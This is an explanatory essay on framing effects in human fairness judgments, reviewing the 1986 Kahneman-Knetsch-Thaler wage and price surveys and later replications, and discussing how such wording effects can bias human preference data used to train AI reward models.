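# Framing effects in human fairness judgments and what they mean for training AI on human feedback

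## What is a framing effect, and how does an AI system learn from human judgments?

In telephone surveys in the mid-1980s, most respondents said it was unfair for a small company to cut wages after its growth had slowed. Other respondents heard instead that the company had withdrawn a bonus worth about as much, and most of them found that acceptable.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler published the pair in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986) as an example of a framing effect, in which people's judgment changes because the description changes, while the outcome stays the same or nearly the same. Psychologists and economists first studied such effects as a puzzle about human rationality. The effects now also matter in practice to AI developers, who train their systems partly on human judgments about which answer is better, kinder or fairer. If the wording changes those judgments,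 it may also change what the system learns from them.

### Frames and invariance

A frame is one of several descriptions of the same outcome. "A wage cut" and "a bonus withdrawn" are two frames for a company paying its staff less. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) originally used the word in a slightly different sense. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, they defined a decision frame as "the decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes, and contingencies" that belong to a choice. In their account, this conception depends on the wording and also on the person's norms, habits and character. An experimenter controls only the wording, so a respondent who hears about a withdrawn bonus may still think of it as a pay cut.

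In their best-known demonstration, students imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and chose between two programs to fight it. One group read that the first program would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72 percent chose the first program. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first program, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of that group chose the first program. But saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

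Such answers violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should get the same verdict. Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 review of their work, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, ranked the main assumptions behind the standard theory of rational choice by how hard they are to give up. Many theorists had already dropped the rule that a chooser should ignore any circumstance in which all the options turn out the same. Some had dropped transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. They all kept invariance, mostly without stating it. A model that represents a gamble as a list of payoffs and probabilities leaves out the wording, so the wording cannot affect the analysis.

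If d1 and d2 describe the same outcome and V is a person's verdict, invariance requires V(d1) = V(d2). Whether a pair of verdicts violates invariance therefore depends on what counts as "the same outcome". Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, left that to the person who judges. Two versions that people recognize as equivalent when they see them together should get the same preference when they see them apart. In the disease problem, subtraction shows that the two versions are equivalent. For pay it is less clear. Someone who looks at the wage cut and the withdrawn bonus side by side might deny that they are the same act, perhaps because a wage is a promise and a bonus is not. That person would not violate invariance by judging them differently.

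Arithmetic alone, though, can show that some fairness judgments conflict. Tversky and Kahneman took an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had asked students about income tax. A government can treat the childless family as the standard case and give families with children an exemption. Schelling's students rejected the idea that rich families should get a larger exemption than poor ones. The government could instead treat the family with two children as standard and charge childless families a premium. When the tax was described this way, the students wanted the childless rich to pay a larger premium than the childless poor. But the exemption and the premium are both the difference in tax between a childless family and a family with two children at the same income, so the students wanted this difference to be larger for the rich in one case and not in the other.

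People could avoid such conflicts if they recoded every description into one standard form before judging it. Human vision does something like this. A white circle seen at an angle in dim light still looks round and white, although the image on the eye is a grey ellipse. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that people don't do this automatically when they weigh options, and they concluded that invariance is "normatively essential, intuitively compelling, and psychologically unfeasible".

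### Two meanings of "fairness"

In computer science, "fairness" usually means a statistical property of an algorithm, such as whether a program that screens loan applications wrongly rejects members of one group more often than members of another. The survey experiments instead study people's judgments of how one party to a transaction treats the other, such as how a shop treats its customers or an employer treats its staff. An AI system could pass every statistical test of bias and still give odd answers about whether it is fair for a landlord to raise the rent.

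Kahneman and colleagues used "it is fair" as shorthand for "a substantial majority of the population studied thinks it fair", and they did not claim that the majority is right. AI developers collect similar information, since their data also records what people say when asked.

### From verdicts to a trained model

A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The pretrained model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to give good answers. Developers usually then apply instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of good replies. Next, preference-based training adjusts the model to produce what human judges, or a model of those judges, rate highly. Its standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes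 as the dominant paradigm for AI.

RLHF starts with annotators, people whom a developer pays or asks to judge texts. Suppose a user has asked an assistant whether an employer acted fairly in cutting wages after a slow year. An annotator reads reply A, which calls the cut unfair, and reply B, which calls it acceptable, then picks the one they think is better. Developers rely on judgments like this because judging is much easier than writing. Many people can tell which of two poems they prefer but couldn't write either.

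Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from an online course on these methods, describes several ways to ask people for their judgments. Annotators for Anthropic's early Claude models marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, so they had to lean one way. The public comparison site Chatbot Arena let people declare a tie, and many products collect only a thumbs up or down. Some annotators rate a single reply from 1 to 5 instead of comparing two. Nearly all developers reduce the answers to pairs of one chosen and one rejected reply, and store any ratings separately. This removes most of the information about how strongly annotators felt. The developers of Llama 2 tried to keep it by requiring a wider gap in scores where annotators had a strong preference, but the Llama 3 team dropped this requirement after seeing diminishing benefits at scale.

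The developer next fits a reward model. This is typically a language model with an extra final layer, so that it reads a prompt and a reply and puts out one number, the reward r. To get from choices to numbers, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability that an annotator prefers reply A is one half when the two replies have equal scores, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73 percent. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result. Only the difference matters, as Lambert stresses in *Lecture 2* of the same course, so a score of 2 does not by itself mean that a reply is good.

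In fitting, the developer starts with the annotators' choices and works back to the scores. The training procedure adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair it computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reply the annotator chose. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the annotator chose A and about 1.31 if the annotator chose B. A choice that the model gave a low probability therefore changes the scores more than one it gave a high probability. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the annotators' choices.

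Last, the developer optimizes the language model against the reward model. The language model writes replies to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The quantity to maximize is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model's starting behavior:

average r(prompt, reply) − β × (distance from the starting model)

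The constant β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Without such a penalty, the language model can start producing strange text that scores well, because the reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments. Annotators don't read most of what the language model writes at this stage, so what they valued can reach the finished system only through the reward model.

### Human ratings, AI judges and written principles in 2026

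Few developers now get all their verdicts from people. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that one human preference judgment costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from an AI judge, a language model that stands in for the annotator, costs less than a cent. Partly for that reason, AI feedback has become the default. But the leading laboratories still buy human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage, and some research finds that it works best to send the hard cases to people and most of the rest to AI judges.

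Written principles guide the AI judge. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticize and revise its own replies. A model also compares pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits a given principle. Those picks then train a reward model, just as human picks would. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list with a longer document that explains the reasons for the values it wants Claude to have. Claude models use that document to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses.

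A rubric does a similar job for a single prompt. It is a weighted checklist, with perhaps five points for an essential fact and minus two for a common mistake, and an AI judge scores each reply against it. People or models can write the rubric. Developers also train specialized evaluators, some on human judgments and some on the judgments of stronger models, according to the overview in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026).

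So people are still involved, but at an earlier stage. They write the principles, label difficult cases and supply the judgments that developers use to check the AI judges. Wording can still affect the result, because a human or AI judge applying a principle, such as one against endorsing unfair treatment, has to rely on some description of the case.

Framing effects are a bias in human data because they push many people's answers in the same direction, so collecting more answers to the same wording does not average them out. This does not fit well with a rule of thumb that Lambert reports from the early debates over AI feedback: human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and more bias.

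### The value behind the answer

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each reply a single number. An annotator's choices may vary around that number, through haste or differences of taste, but the formula assumes the number itself is fixed. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 would justify this assumption. It shows that a person whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing a single scale of value. Lambert thinks essentially none of those conditions hold in RLHF, partly because preferences depend on context and framing. People still use the formula because it works well enough in practice.

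Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identify three assumptions behind the training pipeline: that each annotator has a preference about the reply, that the task captures it, and that combining the answers of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. Researchers have argued a good deal about how to combine answers, but a framing effect calls at least one of the first two assumptions into question, even for a single annotator. If the annotator already had a settled view of how the company treated its workers, and the question captured it, changing the wording should not have changed the answer.

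Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those where one reply is plainly better, probably reflect stable preferences. They expect more trouble with unfamiliar or value-laden questions, where people often have constructed preferences, which they form while answering, based on whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Even constructed preferences can be worth learning from. An annotator who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on it is defensible. But Ghafouri and colleagues think a model should not learn variation that follows surface features such as wording or the order of the options.

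It is hard to tell which of these explains the judgments about wages and bonuses. The training data contain the same labels, "unfair" for the wage cut and "acceptable" for the withdrawn bonus, whether one label reflects a settled view and the other is a slip, both are sound judgments of acts that really differ, or neither opinion existed until somebody asked.

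## What did the original surveys on prices and wages find?

Kahneman and colleagues set out to learn why firms so often pass up easy profits, not to study framing. A popular new car may have a waiting list of several months while its price stays the same, and many employers keep wages steady in a recession even though unemployed people would do the same work for less. In 1981 the economist Arthur Okun had argued that firms hold back because customers are hostile to price increases that higher costs do not justify. If Okun was right, economists needed to know which increases people consider unjustified, and surveys were the simplest way to find out.

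### The telephone surveys

Between May 1984 and July 1985, interviewers telephoned randomly selected residents of Toronto and Vancouver and talked to equal numbers of men and women for about ten minutes each. They read out short stories about imaginary firms. In one, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Respondents could call this completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. Of the 107 people who heard the story, 82 percent called the increase unfair or very unfair.

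The researchers mostly grouped the answers when reporting their results, counting the two favorable ones as "acceptable" and the two unfavorable ones as "unfair". A companion paper, *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986), gave the figures for all four answers to two of the questions. When a landlord raised the rent to cover higher costs, although the tenant lived on a fixed income and would have to move, 18 percent of respondents said "somewhat unfair" and 7 percent "very unfair". When a shop owner cut an employee's wage because other shops now paid less, 34 percent said "somewhat unfair" and 49 percent "very unfair". The researchers published only grouped figures for the framing pairs, so readers cannot tell whether the milder description also led people who still disapproved to judge less harshly.

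Each interview included at most five fairness questions and never two versions of the same question, so every comparison between versions compares separate groups of people. Charness and Levine (2002) kept this design when they reused many of the wage questions in both cities in 1997 for *Changes in the employment contract?*. They reasoned that people who hear both versions may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly.

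Respondents were judging imaginary shops over the telephone and had nothing at stake, but there are signs that they meant what they said. In the surveys, 68 percent said they would go five minutes further to avoid a drugstore that had raised its prices when a competitor had to close temporarily. The companion paper describes an experiment with real money. Students at Cornell University could split $10 evenly with someone who had earlier divided a sum fairly, or split $12 evenly with someone who had kept $18 out of $20. Choosing the fair person cost them a dollar, and 74 percent did so. Neither result compared two descriptions of the same act, so they support the fairness verdicts in general more than the framing effects.

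### The reference transaction and dual entitlement

In the wage question, a small photocopying shop has one employee, who has worked there for six months at $9 an hour. A factory in the area closes, unemployment rises, and other small shops hire reliable people for similar work at $7. Of the 98 respondents who heard that the owner then cut the employee's wage to $7, 83 percent called the cut unfair. Another 125 people heard instead that the employee had left and the owner had decided to pay a replacement $7. Only 27 percent called that unfair, although the shop ends up paying the same wage for the same work.

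Kahneman and colleagues explained the gap with the "reference transaction", a precedent that supplies a normal price, rent or wage and a normal profit for the firm. If the two parties have dealt before, the precedent is usually their last deal, unless its terms were explicitly temporary. A newcomer has no such history, so people look to the going rate. The employee's reference wage is therefore $9 and the replacement's is $7.

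The precedent also depends on the kind of work. In a third story, a house painter who pays two assistants $9 an hour switches to landscaping, where the going wage is lower, and cuts their pay to $7. Only 37 percent of 94 respondents objected, although the workers and the employer were the same.

Once the reference is fixed, each party's gain or loss follows by subtraction:

customer's outcome = reference price − new price

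worker's outcome = new wage − reference wage

firm's outcome = new profit − reference profit

When the store raises the price of a shovel from $15 to $20 after the snowstorm, the customer loses $5 and the store gains $5 on each shovel. If the wholesale price had also risen by $5, the customer would still lose $5 but the store would gain nothing.

The researchers summed up most of their findings in a principle they named dual entitlement. Under this principle, customers, tenants and workers are entitled to the reference terms, and firms are entitled to their reference profit. A firm therefore acts unfairly if it raises its profit above the reference level by imposing a loss on the other party, but it may impose such a loss to stop its profit from falling below that level. Thaler later explained the psychology more simply, writing that buyers and sellers feel entitled to the terms they are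 used to and treat any worsening of them as a loss (quoted in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard Thaler's Contributions to Behavioral Economics*, 2017).

When a firm's costs rise, the two entitlements conflict, and most respondents sided with the firm. This is surprising, because a random sample of adults contains many more customers, tenants and employees than owners. In one story, a grocer pays 30 cents more than usual for each head of lettuce and raises the price by the same amount. Only 21 percent of 101 respondents called this unfair. The rule has little to do with charity, since only 25 percent objected when the landlord raised the rent on a tenant with a fixed income.

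Judgments about wages follow the same pattern. Two groups of 195 people heard about a company that cut wages by 5 percent during severe unemployment. In the group told that the company was making money, 77 percent called the cut unfair, compared with 32 percent in the group told that it was losing money.

Many respondents did not think fairness required a firm to lower its prices when its costs fell. This counts against a simpler explanation of these answers, that people consider a fair price to be the firm's cost plus a normal markup. For the companion paper, interviewers collected 975 responses to stories about a seller of $150 tables who finds a way to save $20 on each. Around half the respondents said fairness did not require any price cut. Even in the cases most favorable to the cost-plus rule, only about a third wanted the seller to pass on the full $20.

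In the main surveys, 47 percent of 100 people thought it unfair for a table factory to keep all of a cost saving. Dual entitlement fits this result better than the cost-plus rule does, because customers lose nothing if they pay no more than before. But opinion was almost evenly divided, so it is hard to speak of a community standard.

People also seem to attach costs to particular objects. In one question, a grocery store has several months' supply of peanut butter when its owner hears that the wholesale price has gone up and immediately raises the price of the jars already in stock. Of 147 respondents, 79 percent considered this unfair. To an economist, the revenue the store gives up by selling an old jar for less than it could charge is as real a cost as a higher bill from the wholesaler. The respondents let firms raise prices to recover the higher bill but expected them to absorb the lost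 revenue.

### Three pairs of descriptions

The framing pairs use this difference between losing something and failing to gain it. In each pair, one group heard about a change that leaves people below an obvious reference point, while the other heard a similar change described as a small raise or as the end of something extra.

| Described as a loss | Judged unfair | Described as a small gain or the end of an extra | Judged unfair |
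|---|---|---|---|
| 7% pay cut, no inflation | 62% of 125 | 5% raise, 12% inflation | 22% of 129 |
| Car sold at $200 above list price | 71% of 130 | End of a $200 discount from list price | 42% of 123 |
| 10% wage cut | 61% of 100 | End of a 10% annual bonus | 20% of 98 |

The gaps are 40, 29 and 41 percentage points. With groups of this size, each gap has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so chance is an implausible explanation for any of them. For the car, which has the smallest gap, the researchers reported a chi-squared statistic of 20.91. If the description made no difference, fewer than one in 100,000 such surveys would produce a value that large.

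In the first pair, a company is making a small profit in a town with high unemployment. A worker who had been earning $100 a day earns $93 after the 7 percent cut. The 5 percent raise brings the wage to $105, but with prices up 12 percent, this buys only what $93.75 bought before. In purchasing power, the two losses are nearly the same size. Most respondents seem to have compared the new wage with the old $100 at face value, which economists call money illusion. By that comparison, the cut imposes a $7 loss that the profitable company cannot justify as protecting its reference profit, while the raise is a $5 gain and so imposes no loss.

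The car pair begins with a shortage. A popular model has a two-month waiting list, but the dealer's costs have not changed, so under dual entitlement the dealer has no excuse for taking more from customers. If the dealer has been selling at list price, that price is the only available reference, and an extra $200 is plainly a loss to the buyer. If the dealer has been selling at $200 below list, there are two possible references. Compared with the discounted price, the buyer loses $200 just as before. Compared with the list price, the buyer merely goes without a favor. (The final price is also lower relative to list in the second case, which matters to whether the two versions are really equivalent.)

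Kahneman and colleagues inferred from the milder verdicts on the lost discount that at least some respondents had used the list price as their reference point. A rough calculation shows how many this might be. Suppose that people who used the discounted price objected 71 percent of the time, as people who heard about the surcharge did. Even if nobody who used the list price objected, the observed 42 percent means that at most 59 percent of the group used the discounted price (0.42 / 0.71 ≈ 0.59). At least 41 percent must then have used the list price, although everyone in the group heard the same words.

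The third pair compares a wage cut with a withdrawn bonus. The company's business "has not increased as it had before", which suggests slower growth and not a loss, so again the firm has little claim to protection. A cut in the basic wage leaves workers 10 percent below their reference, while workers who lose the bonus keep their basic wage and only miss an addition to it. Research on choices between gambles had already found that people mind a loss more than they mind missing an equal gain. *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) puts the difference at about two to one for small or moderate sums of money. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler also used this asymmetry, known as loss aversion, to explain the car and inflation pairs.

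The bonus result fits the theory less well than it first appears to. The workers had received the bonus every year. By the researchers' own rule, people take the most recent pay as the reference unless its terms were explicitly temporary, so losing the bonus should count as a loss and seem about as unfair as the wage cut. Yet only 20 percent objected. The theory can explain this only with the added assumption that the word "bonus" leads people to treat the money as an extra, however regularly it arrives. That is plausible, but the surveys did not measure what anyone took as the reference. The researchers inferred it from the same verdicts it was supposed to explain, so the theory is better at explaining a framing effect afterwards than at predicting one.

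Whatever causes these framing effects, firms can use them, and the party that gains from a favorable verdict is often the one that chooses the description. Kahneman and colleagues predicted that sellers would prefer temporary discounts to cuts in the list price, because customers resist the end of a discount less than a rise in the list price. They also expected employers who pay part of their wages as bonuses or profit shares to meet less resistance when they reduce pay in slack periods. In their 1991 article, they pointed out that merchants who charge more for credit cards always describe the difference as a discount for cash, never as a surcharge for the card.

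### Changed facts and changed amounts

Many of the study's other questions also come in pairs, but most of these pairs differ in their facts as well as their wording, so they don't show framing effects. A current employee whose wage is cut by $2 an hour suffers a loss that a new employee hired at the lower wage does not. Whether a company is making or losing money is also a fact, so a perfectly consistent judge could give different verdicts on the two 5 percent wage cuts.

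Another survey question described a store that had been sold out of Cabbage Patch dolls, a craze at the time, for a month. A week before Christmas, the managers find one in a storeroom and announce that they will sell it to the highest bidder. Of 101 respondents, 74 percent called this unfair. In a version where the proceeds would go to UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, only 21 percent did. The winner could pay just as much in either version, so respondents cannot have objected only to the high price.

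Dual entitlement could explain this result, because the gift to UNICEF removes the store's gain. But the gift also adds a good cause, and the question does not separate the two effects. The companion paper does show that people dislike auctions of scarce goods more generally. When 191 people in Vancouver ranked three ways of distributing football tickets, 4 percent thought an auction was the fairest and 68 percent chose a queue.

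The snow shovel question, probably the best known in the study, was asked in only one version. The answers show that people object when a store raises the price of shovels because of a storm. To test framing, the researchers would have had to ask another group about a store that had been selling $20 shovels at a $5 discount and ended the discount the morning after the storm.

Changing the facts produced larger gaps than changing the description. The gap was 56 points between the current employee and the replacement, 53 points between the two doll auctions, and 45 points between the profitable company and the one losing money. But the wage cut and the lost bonus were 41 points apart, so calling the lost money a bonus reduced disapproval about as much as saying that the company was losing money. This comparison is only rough because the stories differ in other ways.

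By contrast, changing the amount of money sometimes made no detectable difference. In another story, a grocery chain faces competition in most of the many communities where it has stores. In one community it has no competition, and its prices there average 5 percent higher although its costs are the same. Of 101 respondents, 76 percent called this unfair. Other respondents heard that prices were 10 or 15 percent higher, and their answers did not differ significantly.

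Perhaps people were judging the type of act, and disapproved of a firm exploiting customers who had nowhere else to go, whatever the amount. The strongest condemnation in the study fits this explanation. A landlord learns that a tenant has taken a job close to the house and is unlikely to move, and so raises the rent by $40 a month more than planned. Of 157 respondents, 91 percent considered this unfair.

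Another explanation is that nobody who heard about the grocery chain had anything to compare the markup with. It is hard to say whether 5 percent is a lot on its own, and people who heard all three markups would very likely have called 15 percent the worst.

### Groups and individuals

Kahneman and colleagues knew that people judge differently when they can compare. In their companion paper, they imagined two prizes, a week in Paris and a week in Paris plus one dollar. Separate groups would find the prizes equally attractive, yet anyone offered the choice would take the extra dollar. The researchers called a consideration "strong" if it changes people's verdicts on cases they judge separately, and "weak" if it matters only when people compare the cases. The extra dollar is a weak consideration, even though its advantage is perfectly clear.

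In the survey about the $150 tables, comparing different people's answers and comparing each person's own answers gave results in opposite directions. Each person answered two questions, one about a seller who saves $20 through cheaper materials and one about a seller who saves it through a more efficient method. When the researchers compared groups by the question each had heard first, people were, if anything, slightly more willing to let the seller keep the saving when it came from cheaper materials. When the researchers compared each person's two answers, two-thirds had named the same fair price both times, but 62 percent of the rest had named a lower price for the seller with cheaper materials, so they were less willing to let that seller keep the saving. The researchers wanted to predict what the public would reject in ordinary life, where cases usually come one at a time, so they used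 separate groups for the later surveys.

That choice limits what the framing pairs can show. No respondent judged both the wage cut and the lost bonus, so the study did not observe anyone giving contradictory answers. By the same reasoning as in the disease problem, at least 41 percent of people would have given a different verdict had they heard the other version. The share could be as high as 81 percent, with some people switching in each direction, if the 61 percent who object to the wage cut and the 20 percent who object to the lost bonus are entirely different people. The published figures do not identify who would switch or show whether those people would stand by both verdicts after hearing both versions.

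### Description without endorsement

Kahneman and colleagues did not claim that the public's rules are right. In their account, the reference transaction serves as a standard because it is normal, "not necessarily because it is just", and they limited their analysis to cases where nobody disputes that the old terms were fair. People get used to almost any stable arrangement. If dealers begin to charge more than list price for a popular car, customers may resent it at first, but the practice can spread until it becomes the norm and no longer seems unfair. By the same logic, if an employer has underpaid a worker for years, the worker's reference wage is low, and the rule protects only that low wage.

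The surveys also found a link between what people consider fair and what they expect. In one story, Mr. Green, a gardener, pays two workers $7 an hour and learns that equally good workers would accept $6. Some respondents said what would be fair for Green to do, and others guessed what he would actually do. When business was poor, 67 percent said it would be fair to replace the workers or bargain their pay down, and 75 percent expected Green to try to cut labor costs. When business was good, both figures were lower, at 25 and 49 percent. People expected Green to be harder on the workers than they thought fair, especially when business was good.

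The authors were less neutral about framing itself. They wrote that in such cases "form appears to overwhelm substance" and described framing effects in general as the result of inconsequential variations in how a problem is presented. This assumes that a wage cut and a withdrawn bonus differ only in form, and the interviewers did not ask respondents whether they agreed.

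## Have later studies confirmed the effect?

All three framing pairs come from one series of telephone surveys in two Canadian cities. Later researchers have repeated the pair about pay and inflation with business executives and with Italian students, and an economist has asked farm workers and employers in India a similar question. Researchers seem to have followed up much less on the bonus and discount pairs. Many more studies examine related questions, such as how people think about inflation and which price increases they resent, but most of these change something besides the description.

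### Money illusion

Money illusion, the habit of judging sums at face value, would explain why people in 1986 objected far less to the raise below inflation than to the pay cut. In *Money Illusion*, Shafir, Diamond and Tversky (1997) studied this habit with survey questions. In their account, people often consider both a sum's face value and what it buys, but their final judgment leans toward the face value. They did not think that people are simply unaware of inflation.

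One of their questions describes two women who take similar jobs at the same starting salary. One gets a 2 percent raise after a year without inflation. The other gets a 5 percent raise after a year in which prices rose by 4 percent, so her pay buys only about 1 percent more (1.05 / 1.04 ≈ 1.01). Of the Americans asked which woman was doing better "in economic terms", 71 percent correctly chose the one with the 2 percent raise. But only 36 percent of a second group thought she was happier, and 65 percent of a third group thought she was more likely to leave for another job.

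Mees and Franses (2011), in *Are Chinese Individuals prone to Money Illusion?*, compared these figures with answers from more than 400 people in Beijing. Most were economics students, and the rest worked for the technology company Alibaba. The Beijing respondents did better on the economic question, which 82 percent answered correctly. Their answers about happiness and about leaving were almost the same as the Americans', at 39 and 65 percent respectively.

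The two groups differed more on a question about houses. Three people each inherit the same sum, buy a house with it and sell the house a year later. One sells for 23 percent less than the purchase price in a year when prices in general fell by 25 percent, and so gains about 2 percent in real terms. Another sells for 23 percent more when prices rose by 25 percent, and so loses about 2 percent. The third loses 1 percent in a year of stable prices. Among the Americans, 37 percent ranked the sale during deflation as the best deal and 53 percent ranked it as the worst. In Beijing, 64 percent ranked it as the best. Mees and Franses point out that neither sample represents its country. The Americans were travelers at Newark airport, visitors to two shopping malls and students at Princeton.

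More than twenty years after the original study, Ziano and colleagues (2021) repeated it with 604 participants. FORRT's *Money Illusion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the replication as successful. For the income question, they calculated Cramér's V, which runs from 0, when answers are unrelated to participants' groups, to 1, when the group fully determines the answer. It was 0.26 in the original study (95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) and 0.28 in the replication (0.21 to 0.36).

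We can use the same measure to estimate the size of the 1986 framing effects. With two groups and two possible answers, it equals √(χ² / N), where N is the number of respondents. For the car dealer's discount, this is √(20.91 / 253), or about 0.29. The published percentages give about 0.41 for the inflation pair and 0.42 for the bonus pair. The fairness effects were therefore at least as large as the effect that Ziano and colleagues replicated.

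Still, neither the income question nor the house question is about whether anyone acted fairly. The income question also doesn't test framing, because every group read the same description of the two women and only the question changed. People can say that one woman is better off and the other is happier without contradicting themselves, and they may well be right about what makes employees happy. These results support the explanation of the inflation pair, that face value strongly affects how people react to pay, more than they support the framing effect itself.

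### Repeats of the inflation pair

The most detailed repeat of a 1986 pair comes from the University of Verona. Cipriani, Lubian and Zago (2008), in another article titled *Money Illusion*, gave each of 1,277 first-year students one of the two versions in the first week of term, before any had attended a university economics course. They also report the results of a mail survey of 150 business executives that Gorman and Kehr published in 1992.

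| Respondents | Pay cut judged unfair | Raise below inflation judged unfair | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto and Vancouver residents, 1986 study | 62% | 22% | 40 |
| Business executives | 49% | 2% | 47 |
| Verona, languages | 60% | 28% | 32 |
| Verona, law | 48% | 21% | 27 |
| Verona, tourism | 43% | 22% | 21 |
| Verona, economics | 30% | 28% | 2 |
| Verona, mathematics and computing | 36% | 39% | −3 |

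The executives judged both versions more leniently than the Canadian public did, but the gap between the versions was, if anything, wider. Executives presumably understand how inflation affects the value of wages, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their answers.

Among the Verona students, those studying languages, law and tourism showed the effect, though less strongly than the Canadians. Students of economics and mathematics did not show it at all. Cipriani and colleagues conclude that people who are less prone to money illusion tend to choose those two subjects. They don't think the teaching explains the difference, because third-year economics students showed no more sign of correcting for inflation than beginners did.

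That conclusion is more convincing for the mathematicians than for the economists. Mathematics students were almost twice as likely as law students to object to the raise, as one would expect if they had worked out that it was really a loss. Economics students mostly accepted both versions. Some may have done the arithmetic, but others may think that a company can pay less when plenty of people want the jobs, so the description would hardly matter to them. The economics result has a margin of error of about 8 points, which rules out a gap anywhere near as large as the Canadian one. The mathematics sample was smaller, with a margin of about 16 points, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

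Economics students made up 40 percent of the Verona sample, and the gap across all first-year students was only about 12 points. The gap would have been much larger in a sample with more law students. So this framing effect probably has no single correct size, even when the wording stays the same.

The economist Supreet Kaur tested a variant in interviews with 396 agricultural laborers and employers in 34 Indian villages, summarized in Kaur's *Nominal wage rigidity in village labor markets* for Microeconomic Insights. Of the respondents, 64 percent called it unfair for a farmer to cut the daily wage by 5 percent because of a drought. Only 9 percent called it unfair for the farmer to raise the wage by 5 percent while prices rose by 10 percent, although the workers ended up about as badly off. Other respondents heard that the wage stayed the same while prices rose by 5 percent, and 38 percent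 of them called this unfair.

This extra version makes the survey more informative than the original pair. In every version, purchasing power fell by roughly 5 percent, while the wage in rupees fell, stayed level or rose. Disapproval was 26 points lower for the unchanged wage than for the cut, and another 29 points lower for the raise. If people objected only to a lower wage in rupees, nearly all of the drop should have come between the cut and the unchanged wage. The villagers seem to have given the farmer credit for a raise as well as blame for a cut, a pattern that loss aversion alone does not explain.

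Kaur's survey also includes a comparison similar to the bonus pair. When a farmer who had been paying a wage plus food stopped providing the food, only 24 percent of respondents called this unfair, although the food was worth at least as much as the 5 percent wage cut. Losing food is not strictly equivalent to losing money, but the answers fit the idea that people defend a basic wage more strongly than an extra. Local custom also affects judgments of the plain wage cut. In the state of Orissa, 81 percent objected to it, compared with 45 percent in Madhya Pradesh, while the two states gave similar answers about the versions in which the money wage did not fall.

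Actual wages follow the same pattern as these judgments. Using data on more than 600 Indian districts from 1956 to 2009, Kaur found that farm wages rise in years with good rain but on average do not fall in bad ones. The purchasing power of wages falls more easily when inflation is high, because employers can leave pay unchanged while prices rise. Fairness may not be the only reason. Kaur and two coauthors later found that village workers tacitly cooperate to keep wages from dropping below a local floor. People who gain from such a floor have a motive to call any cut unfair.

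### Price increases in a pandemic

Shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to check the 1986 findings about prices. In late spring 2020, Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley asked a nationally representative sample of American adults the snow shovel question (*Price Gouging in a Pandemic*, 2021). Fewer than half called the increase from $15 to $20 unfair, compared with 82 percent of the Canadians. The answers were much the same when a supermarket raised the price of hand sanitizer, or even potato chips, by the same proportion.

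It is hard to say why Americans in 2020 were so much more tolerant. They lived in a different country from the original respondents, and many had recently seen empty shelves. Five dollars also bought much less than in the mid-1980s, so the same price increase was a smaller loss. Whatever the reason, the shovel question has only one version, so the lower figure can't show whether describing the increase differently would change people's judgments.

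Elsewhere in the survey, people were much more tolerant of a moderate price increase if they had first considered a large one. This is close to a pure framing effect, because the price increase was the same and only the preceding question differed. The result also supports the idea that respondents in 1986 judged the grocery chain's three markups alike because they had nothing to compare them with.

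Buccafusco and colleagues also found that people accepted an increase more readily if the store apologized or gave a public-minded reason. When participants learned that the extra revenue would fund paid leave for workers, fewer than one in five called the increase unfair. Funding leave changes the facts, since workers receive money that the owner would otherwise keep. An apology doesn't affect who gets the money, but customers may learn something from it about the store's attitude, and a judge who cares about motives could consistently take that into account.

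One older finding, that people dislike auctions, clearly held up. Fewer than one in five respondents thought it fair to auction bottles of sanitizer, while 97 percent thought it fair to limit each customer to one. Canadians in the 1980s had similarly disliked auctions of dolls and football tickets.

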